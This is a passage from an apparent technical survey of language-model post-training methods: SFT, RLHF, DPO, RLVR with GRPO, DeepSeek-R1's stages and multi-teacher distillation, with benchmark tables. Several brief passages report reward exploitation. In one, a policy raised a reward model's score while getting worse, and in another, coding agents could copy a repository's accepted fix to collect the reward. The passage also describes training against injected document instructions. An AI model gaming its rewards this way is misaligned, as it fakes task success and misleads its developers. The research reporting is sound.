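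Constitutional AI combined prompting, chain of thought, self-criticism, SFT and preference tuning in one training process. It used the self-criticism only to produce training data, unlike Self-Refine and Reflexion, which appeared the following year. The finished model did not need to be given the principles or to revise a first draft.

Crowdworkers compared the models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, in open conversation. They rated the final models more harmless than both the SFT version and models trained with RLHF on human harm labels. Having the AI judge use chain of thought seemed to make the final model slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. The older RLHF models often gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", whereas the new ones usually explained their objections.

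The comparison favored the new method in one respect, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply if both were equally harmless. The workers who labeled data for the older models had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect a change in what the researchers wanted. Written principles make such changes easier, since developers can edit a sentence and generate new labels instead of hiring people to label the data again.

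Self-criticism contributed less than one would expect from the design. When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, even when its revisions were good. The researchers kept the critique step mainly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. Too much reinforcement learning also caused the familiar problem of overtraining, and the model began to tell people who sent harmful prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

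### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA* (May 2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues challenged the need for preference tuning. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 examples, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200, and drew 50 from an existing dataset. Their "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

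Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons with LIMA. LIMA also did better than a version of LLaMA trained on 52,000 examples that another model had generated.

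LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different base models, so the result comparing them does not separate the effect of RLHF from that of the base model. Zhou and colleagues also did not apply RLHF to LIMA, so the experiment could not show how much preference tuning would have added.

They tested the data more directly by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, either filtered for quality and style or unfiltered. Filtering raised ChatGPT's average rating of the model's responses by half a point on a six-point scale. More varied prompts also helped, but adding more examples of the same kind did little.

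LIMA's small training set, which included only 13 examples about harmful requests, left gaps in safety. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit.

### Llama 2: a million comparisons

Two months later, Meta released Llama 2. Its developers agreed with LIMA about the importance of data quality, but they continued training after SFT. Their results improved when they replaced millions of examples from outside datasets with a smaller, better set of their own, which they stopped expanding at 27,540 examples. When they checked 180 of these by hand, the SFT model's answers were often as good as the human ones, so they moved most of the annotation work to comparing model answers. They eventually collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

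Touvron and colleagues trained two reward models because helpfulness and safety can conflict. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, may help the user but are unsafe. The helpfulness model predicted 63.2% of annotators' choices about helpfulness, and the safety model predicted 64.5% of their choices about safety. When annotators had called one response significantly better, these figures rose to 80.7% and 94.3%. Reinforcement learning used the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or the response scored below a safety threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

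Llama 2's developers trained five RLHF versions. To keep the reward models accurate, they collected new comparisons of recent models' responses every week. Until the fourth version, they used only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the developers fine-tune the model on that answer as in SFT. WebGPT had used similar selection each time it answered a question, but Llama 2 used it to create training data, so users did not have to wait for dozens of attempts.

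The number of samples determines which responses rejection sampling can find. If a model gives an excellent answer 10% of the time, 10 independent samples have a 65% chance of including at least one, and 30 have a 96% chance. Like PPO, the method therefore depends on a good starting model.

In later versions, Touvron and colleagues applied PPO after rejection sampling. PPO updates the model throughout training and uses its latest responses, while rejection sampling draws a whole batch from a fixed model. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples for rejection sampling, and the smaller models were trained on its answers. The third version became worse at writing rhymes after training only on samples from the second. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data largely solved this and similar problems.

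Human raters preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts, called 31.5% a tie, and preferred ChatGPT on the remaining 32.5%. The prompts included no programming or reasoning tasks.

### DPO: preferences without a reward model

PPO is demanding to run because it usually involves four models and generates new text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on comparisons with only the policy and the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the ideal solution of the KL-penalized objective, rearranged to give the reward in terms of the ideal policy π′ and the reference model π₀:

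r(x, y) = β log( π′(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. Substituting the policy in training, π, for the ideal π′ gives the DPO loss:

L(π) = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

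As before, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other one. At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the formula predicts an even chance for each response. If training then doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers y⁺ rises to 67% when β = 0.5. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

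The researchers tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The evidence from dialogue was weaker because the public PPO model they tried did no better than its base model. They used the best of 128 sampled answers as a substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better.

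*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as DPO's main advantages over RLHF. The recipe still included SFT. DPO's reference model is usually an SFT model, and where none was available, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

### Online and offline training

DPO in its original form is offline, meaning it learns from a fixed set of responses. PPO is online, because the policy keeps generating new responses for the reward model to score. Both may start from the same human comparisons, so it was not obvious that online training would do better.

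*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates one weakness of offline training with three possible responses, A, B and C. The data contain only one comparison, which ranks A above B.

| Policy | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One solution that minimizes the DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Solution from PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% |

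The DPO loss falls as B becomes less likely relative to A, but it contains no term for C, which may be a terrible response. PPO's KL penalty applies to everything the policy generates, so it prevents the policy from moving towards C. The example is extreme, since a real language model rarely gives any response a probability of exactly zero. But in a larger simulation, DPO also raised the probability of some responses missing from the data.

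Xu and colleagues found that well-tuned PPO beat DPO in all their dialogue and programming tests. PPO's performance depended on settings such as large batches and a slowly updated reference model, which may explain why it had often looked worse in academic comparisons. DPO improved when the preference data was closer to the model's own responses.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran a more controlled test. They used the same loss, closely related to DPO's, for online and offline training. The offline policy learned from a fixed dataset, while the online policy learned from its own new responses, ranked by a preference model trained on that dataset. With more training, both policies first improved and then got worse. The online policy reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the researchers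 searched more extensively for good offline settings. The difference was larger for summaries and helpful dialogue than for the other two datasets.

Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the wider variety of online responses nor the quality of the offline ones accounted for it, and larger policies did not close it. Offline policies were better at identifying the preferred response in a pair but wrote worse responses. Offline training improved when its data came from a model close to the starting policy. The experiments did not use the strongest models of the time, and another model judged the results. Tang and colleagues also compared policies at equal distance from the SFT model rather than at equal compute, and online training usually uses more compute.

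### Llama 3: six rounds without PPO

Meta nevertheless chose DPO for Llama 3, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the developers also tried PPO, but that DPO needed less computation and gave better results, especially at following precise instructions. This need not contradict the experiments above, because Meta trained in six rounds and used DPO mainly on new comparisons of responses from its best recent models. The data therefore stayed fairly close to what the model being trained would write.

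In each round, the developers trained a reward model, sampled roughly 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. They used these answers and other data for SFT, then applied DPO. Lambert and Timbers note that the developers used the reward model only to filter data and did no online reinforcement learning. Annotators sometimes edited the better of two responses to give the reward model a third, even better response to learn from.

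The developers also had to modify DPO. Its loss depends on the gap in probability between two responses, so the preferred response can become less likely as long as the other falls further. They added an SFT loss on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2, which helped prevent this. Both responses also contain formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a message, so training pushed their probability up and down at once, and the model sometimes repeated itself or stopped abruptly. The developers therefore excluded these tokens from the DPO loss.

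By this time models had written most of the SFT examples, so SFT no longer meant mainly imitating people. Some of the examples came from methods that had begun as prompting. Llama 3's developers made about a million programming dialogues by asking the model to solve a problem, explain its reasoning in comments and write tests. If the code failed, the model received the error message and tried again. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. Training the largest model on its own answers without this feedback had not helped and could make it worse, so the improvement depended on information from running the code, as in the experiments on self-correction.

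### Tülu 3: what each stage added

Meta released Llama 3's weights but not its training data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) published a complete recipe, including the data, the code and the model after each stage. The team, led from the Allen Institute for AI, started from Llama 3.1 base models and applied SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this last stage, a program rewards a response only if it can confirm that it is correct, for example by checking the answer to a math problem. The researchers chose DPO over PPO because it was simpler and less expensive, but they did not fully compare the two.

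| Model and measure | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, average of all tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 70B, average of all tests | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 405B, average of all tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| 8B, safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70B, safety | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405B, safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO raised the average score at every model size, but AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges which of two chat responses is better, accounted for about 43% of the total gain at 8B, 54% at 70B and 89% at 405B. The 8B model's AlpacaEval score rose from 12.4 to 33.5, and the 405B model's from 30.4 to 49.8.

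Lambert and colleagues used 939,344 prompts for SFT, more than 900 times as many as LIMA, and preference tuning still made a large difference to how the models' answers compared with others. That counts against stopping after SFT, as LIMA did. DPO changed the 405B model's score on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, only from 55.7 to 55.4, which fits LIMA's claim that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining. Style alone is a less convincing explanation for the gains in mathematics, where the 8B model's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 31.5 after SFT to 42.0 after DPO and 43.7 after RLVR.

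RLVR added little to the average scores because it targeted only a few skills, but it could improve those substantially. The 405B model's MATH score fell from 63.4 to 59.9 after DPO, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3.

Safety scores fell after SFT while the overall averages rose, so the loss doesn't show in the averages. At all three sizes, the SFT model scored highest on the six safety tests, and the 8B model lost 7.6 points by the end of training.

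## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, 2024 to 2026

In Tülu 3, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) was a final stage that improved a few skills. Two months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which relied mainly on RLVR after pretraining. Many developers have since built their post-training around RLVR. SFT still comes near the start, and RLHF has become a smaller part of training.

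### A program in place of a reward model

In RLVR, a program replaces RLHF's reward model. For a math problem, it gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. For code, it runs tests. An agent repairing the Django date bug could earn a reward of 1 if its code passed hidden tests with the clock set to several different years. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes SFT as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste, and RLVR as teaching judgment.

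The main practical difference between learned and rule-based rewards is how long training can continue before the policy exploits the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run in which the score from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while the policy got worse at Codeforces programming contests. DeepSeek's researchers therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training. They trained R1-Zero, a sister model, for 10,400 steps using only rule-based rewards. The two runs had different tasks, so this is not a controlled comparison.

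The KL penalty also matters less. In RLHF, it keeps the policy close to the SFT model, where the reward model is most reliable. A program that checks an answer by comparing two numbers works equally well on unfamiliar text. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set the penalty's strength β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow the policy's drift but did not keep it close to the starting model.

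Agents can still exploit a checker whose tests are correct if the answer is available in their environment. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained coding agents on real repositories, whose history can contain the accepted repair. On the Django bug, an agent could copy the volunteers' fix and get the full reward without working out the date rule. To prevent this, NVIDIA deleted all later changes from each repository and blocked commands that could download them again.

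Checkers also cover only some tasks. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because they were hard to check automatically. It also had no reliable program for judging writing.

### How GRPO scores a group

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO's value function is often a network about as large as the policy. It takes a lot of memory, and the reward is hard to predict partway through long reasoning because the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO has no value function. It samples G responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

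Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, std is the standard deviation, and Aᵢ is the advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a math problem and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the other six less likely. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, even if it belongs to a pointless step in a correct answer or a good step in a wrong one.

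| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. All the advantages are then zero, and the group gives the policy no information about which answer to prefer. The same happens when all eight are correct. When NVIDIA's developers trained a specialist in competitive programming, they removed every problem the model had solved in all eight trial attempts.

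If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G responses in a group fail is (1 − p)ᴳ. With groups of 16, this is about 85% for a problem the model solves once in 100 attempts and 98% for one it solves once in 1,000. RLVR therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes, just as RLHF did. Lambert notes that GRPO usually samples far more responses per prompt than other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the rest of its group.

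The policy then maximizes

J(π) = E[ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where ρᵢ is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The clip function is PPO's limit on each update, here between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and many versions apply it to each token separately. The last term is the KL penalty relative to the reference model π₀.

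GRPO is an algorithm that often appears alongside RLVR, a source of rewards, but DeepSeekMath first used GRPO with a learned reward model, after SFT. This raised its 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark. In a later DeepSeek test, PPO with a common default setting did much worse than GRPO, but it nearly matched GRPO after tuning. GRPO's main advantage there was that it needed less computation and tuning.

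### From o1 to R1-Zero

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. It reported that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length before answering, but did not publish the full recipe. DeepSeek published a recipe for R1, a model with similar results. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1. On Codeforces, o1 was slightly ahead, with a rating of 2,061 to R1's 2,029.

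In an initial experiment, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. The researchers skipped SFT because they suspected that human solutions would limit the ways of reasoning the model could find. Solutions written by people often leave out the steps where they check their work or reconsider an approach.

The model was prompted to reason first and then answer, with each part between its own tags. It received one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format. Each training step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million responses over the full run, compared with 256,000 in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

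R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Its responses also grew much longer, although no reward depended on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Earlier models, when prompted to review their work, had often changed correct answers to wrong ones. R1-Zero learned to review its work in training that gave the accuracy reward only for correct final answers, so training could favor revisions that led to correct answers.

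DeepSeek's researchers describe a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" as an "aha moment". The word became common only after about training step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum response length. Accuracy and response length both jumped at that point, so some of the change may reflect the higher limit.

R1-Zero shows that reinforcement learning can work without SFT, but not that it can create reasoning from nothing. On a problem the base model solves 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers would include at least one correct answer about 93% of the time, so GRPO would usually have a correct answer to reinforce. The base model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model had therefore been trained on many worked solutions,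 even without SFT.

AIME 2024 also took place before the base model's data cutoff of July 2024. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions but could not rule out that paraphrases remained. Memorization is a less likely explanation for R1-Zero's 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad, which took place after the cutoff.

### Why DeepSeek brought SFT back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also weak outside the tasks it had trained on. It followed formatting instructions correctly only 46.6% of the time on the IF-Eval benchmark, compared with 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

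1. **A small SFT stage.** R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of problems, and the researchers kept those that were correct and readable. People rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a model used these as examples for rewriting more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek calls this "cold-start" data.
2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This used the rule-based rewards again, plus a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward slightly lowered coding performance.
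3. **SFT on filtered samples.** The model from stage 2 wrote many solutions, and the researchers kept about 600,000 correct ones. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, then fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set.
4. **Reinforcement learning on all kinds of tasks.** Rule-based rewards covered reasoning for all 1,700 steps. General requests and preference rewards joined in for the last 400.

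The third stage started again from the base model, so the results of the first round of reinforcement learning reached the final model only through the text used for SFT. Here, SFT copied abilities that reinforcement learning had produced.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
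| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (comparisons of chat responses) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The small SFT stage left the model 25 points above R1-Zero on IF-Eval but 19 points below it on AIME. DeepSeek attributes the AIME loss to the dataset's small size. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of that loss and hardly changed the IF-Eval score. R1 was more readable than R1-Zero and better overall, but it never regained R1-Zero's score on GPQA, and its 78.8% on the Chinese olympiad was more than 9 points below R1-Zero's.

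AlpacaEval scores rose by 25.5 points in the last stage. Preference rewards probably explain much of this, although general requests entered training at the same time. Most of the preferences came from DeepSeek-V3 rather than directly from people. It judged each pair of responses four times, with the two in random order, and the researchers kept 66,000 pairs where its judgments clearly favored one response. The helpfulness reward covered only the final answer, while the safety reward also covered the reasoning.

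DeepSeek estimates that the extra training cost only $294,000 in total for R1-Zero, the SFT data and R1, at $2 per GPU-hour and excluding pretraining. It also fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from stage 3, which gave them strong reasoning abilities without any reinforcement learning of their own. Worked examples in the prompt, which had greatly improved PaLM's results in 2022, consistently lowered R1's scores.

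### Several ways to combine skills

R1's developers trained one model in stages. As developers added agent tasks, they tried different ways to combine many skills in one model. Lambert and Timbers outline most of the recipes below.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | From reinforcement learning onward |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (December 2025) | SFT, then DPO | RLVR |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | SFT on text | Joint training on text and images, covering reasoning, coding and agent tasks |
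| MiMo-V2-Flash (January 2026) | SFT | Separate specialists, then distillation into one model |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | SFT | Reasoning, then agent tasks, then general tasks, with distillation across stages |
| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | SFT for each specialist | GRPO for each specialist, then distillation into one model |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) | Extra training on selected text | Three specialist runs, SFT on their outputs, then a final run |
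| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | SFT | RLVR on all tasks, then two rounds of specialists and distillation |

*Olmo 3* (2025) kept Tülu 3's order of SFT, DPO and then RLVR, and found that RLVR gave better results after DPO than directly after SFT. Preference tuning can thus prepare a model for RLVR as well as improve its style.

MAI-Thinking-1 is closest to R1. Microsoft AI (2026) describes long runs of reinforcement learning in which scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain took many more steps than the last. The company wanted abilities to be "learned, not inherited". Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* argues that a model imitating another company's model remains tied to that model's design and adapts poorly to new situations. Microsoft still used SFT on text written by its own models. Its customer page, *MAI Thinking 1*, lists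 SFT on "model-generated completions" alongside reinforcement learning.

NVIDIA used models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B to generate much of the SFT data for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The data included about 370,000 conversations in which an agent used a computer's command line.

### The conflict between skills

Training one skill can damage another, because a model's skills all depend on the same weights. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, calls this a "see-saw" effect. Tülu 3's largest model was a small earlier example, since DPO improved its chat responses but lowered its MATH score.

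NVIDIA's developers describe another difficulty with training on every kind of task at once. Their RLVR stage covered about 15 kinds of task and used 512 prompts per step, with 16 responses to each prompt. An even split would leave about 34 prompts for each kind, and every new kind would reduce that number. Developers also have to balance easy and difficult tasks while the model improves at them at different speeds.

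Multi-teacher on-policy distillation avoids both problems by training each skill separately. For MiMo-V2-Flash, the developers first trained a general model with SFT. They then used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as search, coding, mathematics and safety. Finally, they trained one student model to match each specialist in its own area. Developers can later replace one specialist without retraining the others.

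For V3.2, DeepSeek trained six specialists, used SFT to copy their abilities into one model, and then ran reinforcement learning with GRPO on a mixture of tasks. For V4, it replaced that reinforcement learning step with distillation from more than ten teachers, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

### How a student learns from several teachers

In ordinary distillation, the teacher writes responses and the student learns to reproduce them through SFT, so the student never practices continuing from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response, and the teacher for that kind of task computes how likely it would have been to write each token.

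At each position in the text, the student's loss is the reverse KL divergence

KL(π ‖ π_T) = Σᵥ π(v | s) · log( π(v | s) / π_T(v | s) )

where s is the prompt and the student's text so far, v runs over every possible next token, π is the student and π_T is the teacher. The loss is zero when the two assign the same probabilities. With several teachers, the total loss is a weighted sum, L = w₁ · KL(π ‖ π₁) + … + w_N · KL(π ‖ π_N), and each teacher normally judges only text from its own field.

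Suppose the student is reasoning about the Django bug and has written "The fix should". It might continue with "lower", which leads to another fixed cutoff, or with "compare", which leads to the correct solution.

| Next word | Student's probability | Coding teacher's probability | log(teacher / student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 |
| compare | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.98 |
| add | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

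The reverse KL is 0.60 × 1.79 − 0.30 × 0.98 ≈ 0.78. Training reduces it by moving probability from "lower" to "compare". The values in the last column can also serve as advantages, as in GRPO. If the student writes "lower", that word gets an advantage of −1.79 and becomes less likely.

GRPO would have given every token in the response the same advantage, and only after the tests had run. If all the student's repairs had failed, it would have given no training signal. The teacher can still identify a better word in a failed repair, so distillation is useful for tasks the student rarely solves. The quality of this feedback depends on how well the teacher evaluates the student's text.

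The loss is also closely related to RLHF. InstructGPT's objective was a reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. If we remove the reward and replace the SFT model with a specialist, the remaining KL term is exactly this loss.

The measure is called "reverse" because the student's probabilities, rather than the teacher's, weight the average. It therefore penalizes the student heavily for writing something to which the teacher assigns low probability, but only lightly for leaving out one of the teacher's several good answers. Ordinary SFT on the teacher's text tends to do the opposite. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model with twelve specialists, describes the reverse version as well suited to copying skills because the student concentrates on the continuations to which the teacher assigns the highest probability.

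Recipes differ in how much of the table they compute. MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra use only the row for the token that the student wrote, which takes little compute but is noisy. DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable, so V4 uses every row, one for each of the more than 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

They also differ in whether the student is still rewarded for answers that a checker marks correct. By default, MiMo-V2-Flash's developers add GRPO's advantage to the teacher's, so the student also earns a reward for correct answers. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a model with seven specialists, reports switching off all such rewards during distillation. Without them, nothing directly rewards the student for doing better than its teachers.

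### What survives the merge

For each test, the MiMo-V2-Flash report compares the best teacher with the student before and after distillation. Sometimes the best teacher was a copy of the student.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real code) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
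| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (student) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (student) | 86.2 |

The student matched or passed the best teacher on eight of twelve tests, though usually by less than two points. It scored lower on the other four, which contradicts the developers' statement that the method preserves the best teacher's performance in every field. On BrowseComp, the student gained less than a third of the available improvement. Its creative writing got worse even though the teacher was an earlier version of the student itself, so distillation reduced the see-saw effect without removing it.

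Before-and-after scores do not show whether reinforcement learning on mixed tasks would have done as well. *MOPD*, a paper on the method used for MiMo-V2-Flash, makes that comparison on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Distillation did better than four alternatives: reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, reinforcement learning on one task after another, SFT on the teachers' text, and averaging the specialists' weights.

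The teachers need to resemble the student. NVIDIA's developers trained the teachers and student on different SFT data, and their first attempts to merge them gave poor results. They suspect that the student's text differed too much from the teachers' training data for the teachers to evaluate it well. A brief round of SFT on the teachers' data before distillation helped. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) addresses the same problem by starting the student from the specialists' merged weights and focusing on questions that the specialists can answer but the student cannot. With six specialists in image-and-text tasks, the student recovered 97.0% of their average gain, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method.

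The distillation step itself may not need training. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the matching of each layer as a least-squares problem and computes the exact solution from a few hundred of each teacher's own answers. The merged model was more accurate on average than either of its teachers. The method requires teachers that share a base model, and developers still have to train those specialists with reinforcement learning first.

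Not every model is trained by merging specialists. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used multi-teacher distillation for Super but not for Lightning. Kimi K2.5's published recipe does not mention the technique.

### Where human preferences enter now

NVIDIA's developers used RLHF mainly to train one of Nemotron 3 Ultra's teachers, the chat specialist. They ran several rounds and, after each one, collected new data for whatever the model still did badly. Larger policies were more likely to exploit the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller, so the developers built one from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself. It reasons before scoring and can follow written principles, so the developers can change what it rewards without retraining it, much as in Constitutional AI. They also used RLHF in training the specialist in instructions and facts, to keep its answers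 from getting worse in other ways.

For V4, DeepSeek gave up the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number. On tasks without a checker, the policy itself judges responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small amount of human annotation. This method may leave errors that a separate judge would catch, because the model may miss the same mistakes when judging that it missed when writing. For MiMo-V2-Flash, a language model scores helpfulness and safety against detailed criteria and reference answers.

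Programs can now check some behavior that developers once left to preferences. NVIDIA trained one specialist model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents that an agent reads. A program marks the attack as resisted unless the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted with the attacker's settings. The test is clear, but it measures only that one action.

SFT before reinforcement learning is still standard in the published recipes, and MAI-Thinking-1 is the only model in the table of recipes without it. But RLHF is no longer the main reinforcement learning stage in the recipes that describe their rewards in detail. Most of their reinforcement learning now uses checkers, while human preferences, or a model's estimate of them, shape chat, writing and parts of safety.

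Preferences can still have a large share of the final merge. In one stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super's distillation, the alignment teacher supplied 30% of the training, more than any other teacher. Beam, a model from November 2026, has just two specialists, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging them with the same reverse-KL loss over the full vocabulary.

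Most of this evidence comes from developers that release their models' weights, so it is less informative about the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lambert and Timbers describe the closed recipes of 2024 as having many stages of RLHF, so human preferences may still play a larger part in closed models than in the open recipes of 2026.

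## Is supervised fine-tuning needed first? Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most published training recipes put SFT before reinforcement learning, but their success does not show that every step is necessary. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to test the steps separately, mostly on small models and mathematics problems. They disagree on whether SFT has to come first, and much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what the starting models could already do.

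### A puzzle about the reward model

RLHF puts a reward model between the human comparisons and the policy, while DPO trains the policy on the comparisons directly. RLHF performs better in most experiments, even though Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that its extra step should not help. A reward model can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any, even when it scores new responses.

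Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards. A policy can express rewards because DPO treats its log-probabilities as rewards. Both methods must also find the exact best solution. The result holds for any amount of data, so if RLHF does better in practice, at least one of these conditions must not hold.

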